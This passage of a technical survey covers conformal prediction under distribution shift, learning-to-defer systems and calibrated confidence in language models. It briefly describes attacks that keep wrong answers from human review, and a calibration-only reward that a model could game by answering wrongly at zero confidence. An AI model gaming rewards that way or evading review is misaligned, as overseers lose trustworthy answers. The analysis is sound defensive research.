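The library may know which kinds of question it gets but not next month's proportions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the new data mix the same groups as the calibration data. They train a classifier to estimate the probability $\lambda_k$ that an input belongs to group $k$, and choose the smallest threshold $q$ for which

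$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of calibration examples in group $k$ and $m_k(q)$ is how many of them score at most $q$.

One version averages $\lambda_k$ over a batch of new inputs and uses a single threshold for the batch. The classifier can be wrong about individual inputs as long as it gets the proportions right on average in every mixture that might occur. Another version uses each input's probabilities separately, so it works on single questions. Wang and colleagues claim a full coverage guarantee for this version if the classifier gives the best possible probabilities.

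The proof of that claim has a gap. It treats an input from group $k$ as exchangeable with that group's calibration examples, but the threshold now depends on the input. Questions that could belong to either group may be harder than the rest of both groups. Suppose the two groups are equally common, the target is 90%, and large calibration sets have these proportions per 100 questions:

| Kind of question | From group A | From group B | Score of the true label | Threshold | Covered |
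| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly A | 91 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| Clearly A | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | no |
| Clearly B | 0 | 86 | 0.1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Clearly B | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | no |
| Could be either | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | no |

Even with the best possible classifier, the sets cover only 177 of 200 questions, or 88.5%. The batch version would use a single threshold of 0.3 and cover 181, or 90.5%.

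The gap did little harm in the experiments. Wang and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 26 groups and drew 100 random mixtures, most of them dominated by a few groups. With a coverage target of 95%, standard conformal prediction fell short on some mixtures, while both versions stayed near the target on all of them. A cruder method, which always uses the hardest group's threshold, never fell short but produced far more coverage than necessary.

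A third method needs no group labels. It keeps the 10% of calibration examples most similar to the new input and gives the closest ones the most weight. It has no proof of coverage, and it met the target on most but not all of the mixtures.

They also used this method to try to flag a chosen share of the wrong answers that the language model LLaMA-3-8B gave on mixtures of trivia and mathematics questions. Standard calibration came close to that share on average, but the share it flagged varied more between mixtures than it did with similarity weighting.

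### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. Instead it needs the right answer after every prediction. The wrapper builds its set for case $t$ with a miss rate of $\alpha_t$. It then records $\text{err}_t = 1$ if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and updates the rate:

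$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the rate by 0.045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The wrapper returns every label if the rate falls to 0 or below, and an empty set if it reaches 1.

Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

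The rate can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because a set with every label never misses and an empty set always does. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as $T$ grows. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the bound on the gap between the observed miss rate and the target is 19 percentage points after 100 cases and 1.9 points after 1,000.

The argument holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary, and for any score, even random noise. Because it is this general, it gives no guarantee about a single case. If easy questions arrive in the morning and hard ones in the evening, the library could have no misses in the morning and 20% in the evening and still average 10%.

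Unlike the weighting methods, the update responds when the right answers change. After an election, three misses in a row would lower the rate from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next set would contain every label. But all questions share one rate, so mistakes about the prime minister also enlarge the sets for chemistry questions. The library would also have to learn the right answer to every question, including those it had answered with apparent confidence.

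Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how far coverage fell on business data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The predictors were sets of decision trees trained to fill in fields in supply-chain records, such as the payment terms of a sale. Training used data from before February 2020, and calibration used part of the data from February to July. Lee then compared coverage on the rest of that period with coverage on later records. The target was 90%, and the figures are averages over 50 trained models per task:

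| Field to predict | Possible labels | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms (sale) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
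| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

All eight tasks had the same change of period, but coverage barely changed on the sales office task and fell by 77 points on the payment terms task. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, and the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to how much coverage was lost. On the worst tasks, the prediction sets became smaller as coverage fell, so treating small sets as a sign of confidence would have been misleading.

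The models for shipping condition and sales group relied most on the document number, and only about 2% of the numbers matched between the training and test data. New documents get new numbers in any year, so the pandemic may not fully explain the drop in coverage. However, coverage fell 6 to 143 times less in a comparison using only 2018 and 2019 data.

Lee proposes a warning sign that engineers can compute before deployment: the top feature's share of the model's total feature importance. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. The correlation was only 0.43 for small neural networks, so the measure probably wouldn't help with the library's language model.

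Adaptive conformal inference raised long-run average coverage by 60 points on payment terms, 48 on shipping condition and 72 on sales group. For shipping condition, the sets grew to about 30% of the 45 labels, which Lee considers usable. For sales group, they contained 74% to 89% of the 459 labels, or at least 340 candidates per record, so they were of little use to anyone filling in the field.

### UniCR's claim to stay valid under shift

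UniCR, a 2025 method for deciding when a language model should refuse to answer, combines several signs of uncertainty into one probability of being correct and sets its refusal threshold with conformal risk control. The paper claims that the method remains valid under distribution shift, but conformal risk control also relies on exchangeability.

Suppose a gate limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. If a tenth of the questions are hard, the gate can meet this limit with wrong answers on 2% of easy questions and 32% of hard ones, since $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 32 = 5$. If half the questions become hard and those two rates stay the same, the overall rate rises to 17%.

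The claim would be true under the much stronger assumption that the combined probability equals $\eta_h(x)$ for every question. Chow's rule would then limit the risk on each released answer whatever the mix of questions. Calibration on average doesn't establish this equality, and no calibration set can confirm it for every input. Even if it held, a change in the right answers would invalidate the limit. A gate of this kind can improve results on shifted data, but its stated error limit holds there only if the engineers add an assumption, such as known density ratios, or keep collecting labelled outcomes.

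### The same questions with different model settings

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but engineers change how the model runs. Doula and Mühlhäuser call this *inference-time model shift*. They varied *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the temperature used to turn logits into token probabilities. They tested all 12 combinations of three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), without retraining the models.

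Temperature matters because the usual conformal score is one minus the label's probability. Suppose the logits are (4, 1, 0) and the second label is right. Its score is 0.836 at a temperature of 2 and 0.998 at 0.5. If calibration at 2 gave a threshold of 0.85, the prediction set includes the right label at 2 but excludes it at 0.5, even though the labels are ranked the same at both temperatures.

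Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small language models on four benchmarks with a 90% target. In the main experiment the model always ran in 4-bit form at a temperature of 0.5, while calibration used each of the 12 settings in turn. These are averages over the eight models:

| Benchmark | Calibrated on the same setting | Mean over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
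| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, where the lowest coverage for a single model was 44.3%. The faulty prediction sets also looked better than the correct ones because they were smaller, with an average of 4.0 answer options instead of 7.1. Coverage hardly changed on MobileActions, which tests whether a model picks the right function on a phone.

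Coverage can also fail when the model is used at a higher temperature than the one used for calibration. On DBPedia-14, where the task is to sort texts into 14 topics, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage averaged 22% when each of the four temperatures was paired with its worst calibration setting. The prediction sets contained 0.22 labels on average, so at least 78% of them were empty. A likely reason is that the model is right on more than 90% of these texts, so calibration at a low temperature produces a very strict threshold, which even the top label may fail to meet at a higher temperature.

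It is less clear how much of the damage comes from quantization. Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5, averaged over the three levels of precision, and found almost the same results on MMLU-Pro as before. They conclude that a change in either temperature or quantization alone is enough to cause the problem. But the calibration settings in these averages still differed in both temperature and precision, so the averages can't separate the two effects.

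If the engineers know which setting the model will use, they can calibrate on that setting. If the settings vary in stable proportions, they can pool calibration data in the same proportions, which guarantees coverage on average across settings but not for each one. Pooling in equal shares gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro in the main experiment, because the model in use always had the same setting.

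Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two cautious methods for cases where the model's settings are unknown at the time of use. The simpler one computes a separate threshold for each possible setting and always uses the largest. A larger threshold can only add labels to the prediction set, so the guarantee holds for all of those settings. The method needs no extra labeled data, because the same calibration questions can be reused for each setting.

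The other method estimates which settings are plausible for the current input. It computes how large the prediction set would be under each threshold, uses a second conformal step to list the settings that fit, and takes the largest threshold on that list. Both steps can fail, so each gets half of the 10% error allowance. The thresholds must therefore be set for 95% coverage instead of 90%, and the method produced larger sets than the simpler one despite adapting to the input. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it holds on average over settings rather than for each one.

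The cost depends on the setting in use. These are average set sizes on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options:

| Method | 4-bit, temperature 0.5 | 4-bit, average over four temperatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated on the same setting | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Largest threshold | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Plausible settings only | 8.6 | 9.2 |

The largest threshold adds few unnecessary labels at a temperature of 0.5, because that setting already requires one close to it, but adds many at higher temperatures. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the mean set size, averaged over the four temperatures, from 2.0 to 3.8 of the five options.

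A library with access to the logits could avoid the temperature problem by computing its scores at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the model uses to write its answers. It can't do the same for quantization, which changes the logits themselves. If the library's supplier switches to a form of quantization that wasn't on the list, even the largest threshold has no guarantee.

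## Learning to defer to a person or another model

A selective predictor withholds an answer that is likely to be wrong, whether or not anyone else would do better. In *learning to defer*, the system can pass the question to an *expert* (a person or another model), and the decision also depends on how likely the expert is to be right. Researchers call the gate in such a system a *rejector*.

### The deferral loss and the best rule

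Let $M$ be the expert's answer and $r(x)$ the rejector's decision, which is 1 to defer and 0 to keep the predictor's answer. As before, a wrong answer costs 1, and asking the expert costs $c$. In the form used by Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, the expected loss of the whole system is then

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-r(X))\,\mathbf{1}[h(X)\ne Y]+r(X)\,(\mathbf{1}[M\ne Y]+c)\bigr].$$

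Write $\eta_e(x)$ for the expert's chance of being right on question $x$. Keeping the predictor's answer has an expected loss of $1-\eta_h(x)$, and deferring has one of $1-\eta_e(x)+c$. The best rule is to defer when

$$\eta_e(x)-c>\eta_h(x).$$

Three cases show how it works:

| Predictor's chance | Expert's chance | Cost of asking | Loss if kept | Loss if deferred | Best decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
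| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Defer |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Keep |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Keep |

In the last case, a gate with a fixed threshold of 0.8 would have sent the question to an expert who is more likely than the model to get it wrong. If the expert is always right, the rule reduces to Chow's rule with $d=c$.

Librarians may have time for only a few questions. The best ones to defer are those with the largest difference between $\eta_e(x)$ and $\eta_h(x)$, which aren't always those the model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the model has a 0.30 chance of answering one question correctly and the librarian 0.35, while on another the chances are 0.70 and 0.95. Deferring the first adds 0.05 to the expected number of right answers and deferring the second adds 0.25, but a gate based only on the model's confidence would defer the first.

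### Joint training and frozen predictors

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag gave the first training loss for it that provably leads to the best rule when minimised. Both methods train the predictor and rejector together, so a small model can neglect the questions that the expert handles well and use its capacity on the rest. This advantage depends on the model's limited capacity. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the formula for the best unrestricted classifier is the same with or without an expert.

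With a frozen predictor, engineers can train only the rejector. This is the library's only option if it rents its model from a supplier. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed such a *post-hoc* method in 2022, and Mao and colleagues followed with a two-stage method in 2023. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes two-stage methods as ones in which engineers first train the predictor, then hold it fixed and treat it as one more expert that the rejector can choose.

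Learning to defer normally requires every expert's answer to every labelled example, which is expensive when the experts are people or large models. DeSalvo and colleagues reduce this cost by picking one expert at random for each example, then randomly deciding whether to request its answer. They request answers more often when the rejectors that still fit the data differ on the example. An answer that had a 20% chance of being chosen counts five times in training, which keeps the averages correct. In their experiments, this method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries.

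### Surrogate losses and consistency

The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly. A small change in the rejector's parameters usually leaves all its decisions, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training. When a decision does flip, the loss jumps. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth *surrogate* loss.

Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, give a simple surrogate for a frozen predictor. The rejector outputs a number $s$ and defers when $s$ is at least 0. If $a$ is the loss from the predictor's answer on a training example and $b$ is the loss from deferring, including the cost of asking, one version of their surrogate is

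$$a\log(1+e^{-s})+b\log(1+e^{s}).$$

For questions on which these losses average $A$ and $B$, the minimum is at $s=\ln(A/B)$. This is positive exactly when deferring has the lower expected loss, so the sign of $s$ gives the best decision. In the three cases above, $s$ is 0.81, −0.41 and −0.22.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate works differently, by adding "defer" as an extra label next to the $K$ ordinary ones. If $q$ is the softmax output over all $K+1$ labels, the loss on an example is

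$$-\log q_y-\mathbf{1}[M=y]\log q_{\text{defer}}.$$

The second term rewards deferral only when the expert was right. Suppose the two possible answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the expert has a 0.90 chance of being right. The loss is lowest when the three outputs are 0.29, 0.24 and 0.47, which are proportional to these probabilities. The deferral output is the largest, so the system defers.

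A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing its average also minimizes the deferral loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for a standard surrogate. If the surrogate's average is within $u$ of its minimum, the deferral loss is within $2\sqrt{C_0u}$ of its own minimum, where $C_0$ is an upper limit on the loss from a decision. When $C_0 = 1.1$, a surrogate average 0.01 above its minimum guarantees only that the deferral loss is within 0.21 of its minimum. Consistency also assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted rejector, so a consistent surrogate can still perform badly on a small calibration set.

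An inconsistent surrogate can fail even with unlimited data. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which the system chooses an expert and also decides whether to acquire extra information for that expert. The first expert's total cost is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and the second expert's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information. With exponential losses, minimizing this surrogate selects the expert with the smallest $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are an expert's two costs. This value is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second, at a cost of 0.20 instead of 0.10.

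### Learning from the questions that only one gets right

With one expert and no cost of asking, post-hoc deferral needs no special loss at all. Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, prove that it reduces to ordinary classification. Suppose the library has a record of 1,000 questions that both the model and a librarian answered:

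| | Librarian right | Librarian wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 700 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 160 | 60 |

The model and the librarian are both right or both wrong on 760 of these questions, so deferring on them doesn't change the number of errors. The rejector can be any standard classifier trained on the other 240 to predict which of the two is right. The model gets 780 questions right if it answers all of them, and the librarian gets 860. A perfect rejector would get 940.

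The reduction works because questions that both the predictor and the expert get right add equally to $\eta_h(x)$ and $\eta_e(x)$. The difference $\eta_e(x)-\eta_h(x)$ is therefore the chance that only the expert is right minus the chance that only the predictor is right. It is positive when, on questions that only one of them gets right, that one is more likely to be the expert.

If asking the librarian has a cost $c$, deferring a question that both the model and the librarian get right wastes $c$. Suppose $c$ is 0.10 and, when exactly one of the two is right, it is the librarian 75% of the time. If such cases make up 40% of one kind of question, deferring raises accuracy by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which justifies the cost. If they make up only 10% of another kind, the gain is 0.05, and the library should keep the model's answer. A classifier trained only on the 240 questions would treat both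 kinds the same, so the library would also have to estimate how often exactly one of the two is right.

Clivio and colleagues used the reduction to combine two ways of deciding which of two variables causes the other. The predictor is a statistical method that uses only measurements of the variables, and the expert, typically a language model, uses only descriptions of them. They tested the combination on the Tübingen pairs, a standard benchmark for this task, using artificial experts with a preset accuracy in each field, such as medicine or physics. This gave the rejector a clear pattern to learn. The combination did better than either method alone and better than deferring at random.

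### Deferral by density ratio

Soen and colleagues fit a rejector by comparing two reweighted versions of the data. One gives more weight to inputs on which the frozen predictor has a low loss, and the other gives more weight to inputs on which the expert has a low loss. If an input is much more common in the expert's version than in the predictor's, the system should defer it to the expert.

Each version minimises the average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the real data. The penalty is $\gamma$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The resulting weight on an input is proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}/\gamma}$. If the loss is the expected number of errors, the ratio of the predictor's weight to the expert's is, apart from a constant factor,

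$$\rho(x)=e^{(\eta_h(x)-\eta_e(x))/\gamma}.$$

The best rule is to defer when the ratio is at most $e^{-c/\gamma}$, which is about 0.82 for $\gamma=0.5$ and $c=0.10$. If the predictor is at 0.55 and the expert at 0.90, the ratio is $e^{(0.55-0.90)/0.5}\approx 0.50$, so the system defers. If the predictor is at 0.90 and the expert at 0.95, the ratio is about 0.90, so the system keeps the predictor's answer.

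The expected losses are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to estimate the ratio. Each labelled example enters the training data twice, once in a "predictor" class and once in an "expert" class. The first copy's weight depends on how well the predictor did on the example, and the second's on how well the expert did. If an error has a loss of 1 and $\gamma=0.5$, a copy has weight 1 for a right answer and 0.14 for a wrong one. The classifier needs the expert's answers only during training, so afterwards it can score a question before anyone asks the expert.

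This practical version doesn't always rank questions in the same order as the best rule. Suppose the predictor and expert have chances of being right of 0.10 and 0.25 on one question, and 0.75 and 0.95 on another. Deferring the second question gains more (0.20 compared with 0.15), but the estimated ratios are 0.63 for the first and 0.82 for the second, so the first is deferred sooner. Soen and colleagues prove that, when the loss counts errors, using different values of $\gamma$ for the predictor and expert can remove this distortion for any one fixed cost.

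They tested the method on CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images. The experts were usually larger image classifiers, and the rejector was a small network that took only the predictor's output probabilities as input. In some tests they trained the classifiers on wrong labels or gave them few examples of most classes. In others they made the expert a specialist by removing 80% of its training examples outside certain classes.

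The density-ratio method performed about as well as its competitors on clean data and came first or second on the altered data. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, deferring to a specialist whenever the predictor's confidence was low worked extremely badly, probably because many low-confidence images lay outside the specialist's area. A two-stage surrogate method did just as badly there.

The strongest competing method used regression to predict the difference in correctness between predictor and expert. It beat the density-ratio method on CIFAR-100 with few examples of most classes and on DermaMNIST with a specialist, though its results there varied more between runs. The regression method failed badly with a specialist on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. One of the two versions of the density-ratio method also lost accuracy on PathMNIST, so the choice of loss matters.

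Engineers can change how often the system defers by moving the threshold, without retraining. This worked well in the experiments, but the proofs cover only one cost and threshold at a time.

When the expert is a larger language model, the system can hand over only part of the answer. Rayan and Tewari train rejectors that request individual tokens from the expert or hand over the rest of the output from a chosen point. Early help can stop a mistake from spreading through the rest of the text. On summarizing news and planning short routes through many cities, partial deferral was more accurate than deferring whole outputs at the same cost. Requesting single tokens works only if the expert can continue text started by another model.

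### Experts whose accuracy changes

People's accuracy changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms, and the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rejector fitted to average performance would defer too little when the expert is fresh and too much when the expert is tired.

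The best rule stays the same except that $\eta_e(x)$ now depends on the time. Tiredness changes the decision only if it changes which side of the comparison is larger. Suppose the model has a 0.80 chance of answering a question correctly and asking the librarian is free. The library should still defer if the librarian's chance falls from 0.95 to 0.85 by evening, but it should keep the model's answer if the librarian's chance falls to 0.75.

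Mou and colleagues tested this with recorded human answers from CIFAR-10H, a project in which 2,571 online workers labelled the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each worker labelled 200 images in order, and average accuracy was 94.9%. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second. Nine of them had passed the project's attention checks.

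The experiment used three of the 18 workers, chosen because their accuracy changed in distinct ways. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another had a brief lapse and recovered. The third declined more gradually in the second half before partly recovering. No worker had labelled the training images, so Mou and colleagues simulated each worker's answers to them, using the worker's accuracy at each point in the session. They then tested the systems both on simulated answers and on the workers' 200 real answers.

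They compared a system that ignores time with two that don't. One has a separate deferral output for each of 50 time steps. The other uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and receives feedback on whether the expert's latest deferred answer was right. All three trained the predictor together with the rejector, so none is a wrapper around a frozen model. These are the accuracies in percent, with simulated answers first and real ones second:

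| System | Sudden decline | Brief lapse | Gradual decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores time | 90.4 / 87.7 | 91.5 / 89.0 | 93.9 / 95.3 |
| Separate output per step | 93.8 / 92.2 | 93.5 / 90.7 | 94.9 / 95.6 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 / 91.5 | 93.7 / 90.8 | 94.8 / 96.1 |
| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.3 / 91.2 | 93.6 / 91.0 | 94.8 / 96.0 |

On the real answers, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the system that ignores time. The last gain could be due to chance. In the simulations, both time-aware systems also beat the worker alone and the classifier alone, but Mou and colleagues don't report those comparisons for the real answers.

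This is weaker evidence than a live trial because the workers had finished before the deferral system existed. The accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers used in the test, so the systems had in effect learned in advance when each worker would fail. That may explain why feedback added so little. A worker's next session could follow a different curve, and feedback would then matter more. When Mou and colleagues lowered the first worker's simulated accuracy by a further 15 points for part of the session, feedback added up to 0.58 points.

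They also simulated a radiologist over a working week on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays. Accounting for time raised the average AUROC of the combined system from 0.792 to 0.837. However, they had exaggerated the changes in the radiologist's accuracy, because realistic changes were too small to affect the deferral decisions. The experiment shows that the method can adapt to an expert whose accuracy changes a lot, but it gives no reason to expect a gain with real radiologists.

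A third experiment, on abusive Twitter posts, allows a rough comparison with the expert and the classifier alone. In one simulation, the expert's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, averaging 77.5%, while the classifier's was about 88%. The system that ignores time reached 90.7%, and the recurrent one reached 92.1%. About two thirds of the recurrent system's gain over the classifier therefore came from deferral itself, and the rest came from tracking the expert's decline.

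### How deferral fails

Deferral can fail when the questions or their correct answers change after training. Soen and colleagues assume that the rejector's training data come from the same distribution as the questions in use, and warn that a shift could noticeably lower performance. After a change of prime minister, for example, the librarian knows the new answer but the model gives the old one. The rejector was trained on records in which the model was right, so it still sends the question to the model. A change in the mix of questions can also give the librarians too much work, even if every deferral decision is correct. If chemistry questions are the only ones the library defers and their share rises from 10% to 50%, the librarians get five times as many questions.

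The expert can change in ways other than getting tired. If a historian replaces the chemist at the enquiry desk, a rejector fitted to the chemist's answers will send the historian the wrong questions. Mou and colleagues point to a method by Tailor and colleagues that learns from many experts how to adapt to a new one.

Experts may also start to rely on the system. Suppose the model has a 0.55 chance of answering a question correctly and a librarian working alone has a 0.90 chance. If the librarian sees the model's answer and copies it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, the librarian's chance falls to 0.62. Subtracting a deferral cost of 0.10 leaves 0.52, which is below the model's 0.55, so deferring is no longer worthwhile. The drop wouldn't appear in records of the librarian's answers from before the system was introduced. Hiding the model's answer until the librarian has replied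 would prevent this kind of copying.

The system may not detect these changes, because it receives the expert's answers only to the questions it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired librarian, it gets no evidence when the librarian recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback.

Finally, someone may attack the rejector. A rejector is a classifier, so a small change to an input might alter its decision without changing the predictor's answer. An attacker could use this to keep a wrong answer away from human review, or could flood the experts with questions that the system is sure to defer. If the rejector learns from feedback, false records of the expert's mistakes could make it respond as if the expert had really become less accurate. Soen and colleagues also warn that deferral patterns can leak private information, such as a loan applicant's demographic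 group. In their experiments, both they and Mou and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the rejector, so the results don't show how well it would resist.

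## Confidence computed inside the model

Most of the wrappers described so far estimate confidence from a predictor's outputs. A language model may also compute an estimate of its own correctness. Engineers can access this *internal confidence* by asking the model, fitting a probe to its activations, or training the model to report it. Asking and probing leave the weights unchanged, but training usually changes the predictor.

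### Asking the model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a widely used way to ask a model whether its answer is right. The model answers a question, then judges its own answer true or false, and the probability it gives to "True" is its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging calibration that improved with model size. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

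Asking a model to state its confidence as a number has worked less well. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and state its confidence as a decimal. Before any further training, it got 43.9% of the problems right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 47.2% and an AUROC of 0.64.

Part of the problem is that the model samples the number as text. If it has a 60% chance of writing 0.9 and a 40% chance of writing 0.5, the reader sees only one of them, while the weighted average, 0.74, uses both. Computing this average from the digit probabilities raised the AUROC to 0.77 without any training. The ECE hardly changed, at 44.2%, so the library would still have to rescale the result.

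### Reading activations with a linear probe

A linear probe takes the vector of activations $h(x)$ at one layer and one position in the text and returns

$$c(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}.$$

Engineers run the frozen model on labelled questions, store the activations, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression. This is Platt scaling with thousands of inputs instead of one. The activation vector often has more entries than the calibration set has questions, so a probe can fit the calibration labels perfectly and still fail on new questions. Engineers therefore penalise large weights or compress the vector before fitting.

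Probes are easy to overrate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) documents several ways this happened in earlier versions of the same work. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which runs its 48 layers four times for every token. One probe read the reasoning up to the line that gives the final answer. A later audit found that 56% of the answers stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been checking an existing answer rather than predicting one.

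The labels were also faulty, because many of the answers marked wrong had been cut off by the token limit. On a set of school mathematics problems, 60.6% of answers were marked correct with a limit of 224 tokens, but with 448 tokens 94.2% of the readable answers were correct. An earlier paper had also split related examples at random between training and test data, which inflated its results.

Kirin then ran a stricter test on 599 new logic puzzles. The probe used activations from only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. However, a probe could do this simply by recognising hard puzzles.

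### Why a squared-error reward elicits honest confidence

Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of being right and reports a confidence $q$. Under a squared-error loss it pays $(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so its expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when $q=p$. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If the score were absolute error instead, a model with $p=0.7$ would do best by claiming certainty, because its expected error, $0.7-0.4q$, is lowest at $q=1$.

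Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because the remaining loss $p(1-p)$ is zero at $p=0$ as well as at $p=1$. A model could earn full marks by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in them. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this with *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), which adds a reward for correctness. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

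$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

At $q=0.8$, the reward is $1-0.04=0.96$ for a right answer and $-0.64$ for a wrong one. If the model's reported confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so choosing the answer more likely to be right always increases the expected reward.

In theory, then, improving calibration doesn't require giving up accuracy. But in experiments by Fan and colleagues, RLCR was somewhat less accurate than training on correctness alone, reaching 68.2% rather than 70.6% on mathematics problems and 55.3% rather than 58.1% on programming problems.

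Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of $2q-q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones, which is the same formula multiplied out. On factual questions, ECE fell from 38.3% to 4.9%, the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Reporting 35.8% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones as well as to lower its confidence.

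They also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If writing the marker doesn't change the answer, it gives a higher expected reward when $3.5p > 5p-2(1-p)$, which means the chance of being right, $p$, is below about 57%. The reward therefore trains the model to apply Chow's rule to its own answers.

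The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of the accuracy gain may come from formatting, since the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can output a confidence estimate before it starts to reason or after it has an answer. Before reasoning, the best estimate is the model's average success rate on the question. Afterwards, the estimate can also reflect how that particular attempt went. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give both estimates. During training, the model attempts each question several times. A squared-error reward compares the first estimate with the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second with whether that particular attempt succeeded.

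They compared this with simplified versions of earlier methods, using models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems. These are some of the results, with CALIBER scored on its second report:

| Training | 7B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | 30B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 21.1% | 0.502 | 78.9% | 16.2% | 0.528 | 83.3% |
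| Confidence before reasoning only | 7.0% | 0.681 | 80.1% | 2.3% | 0.508 | 82.8% |
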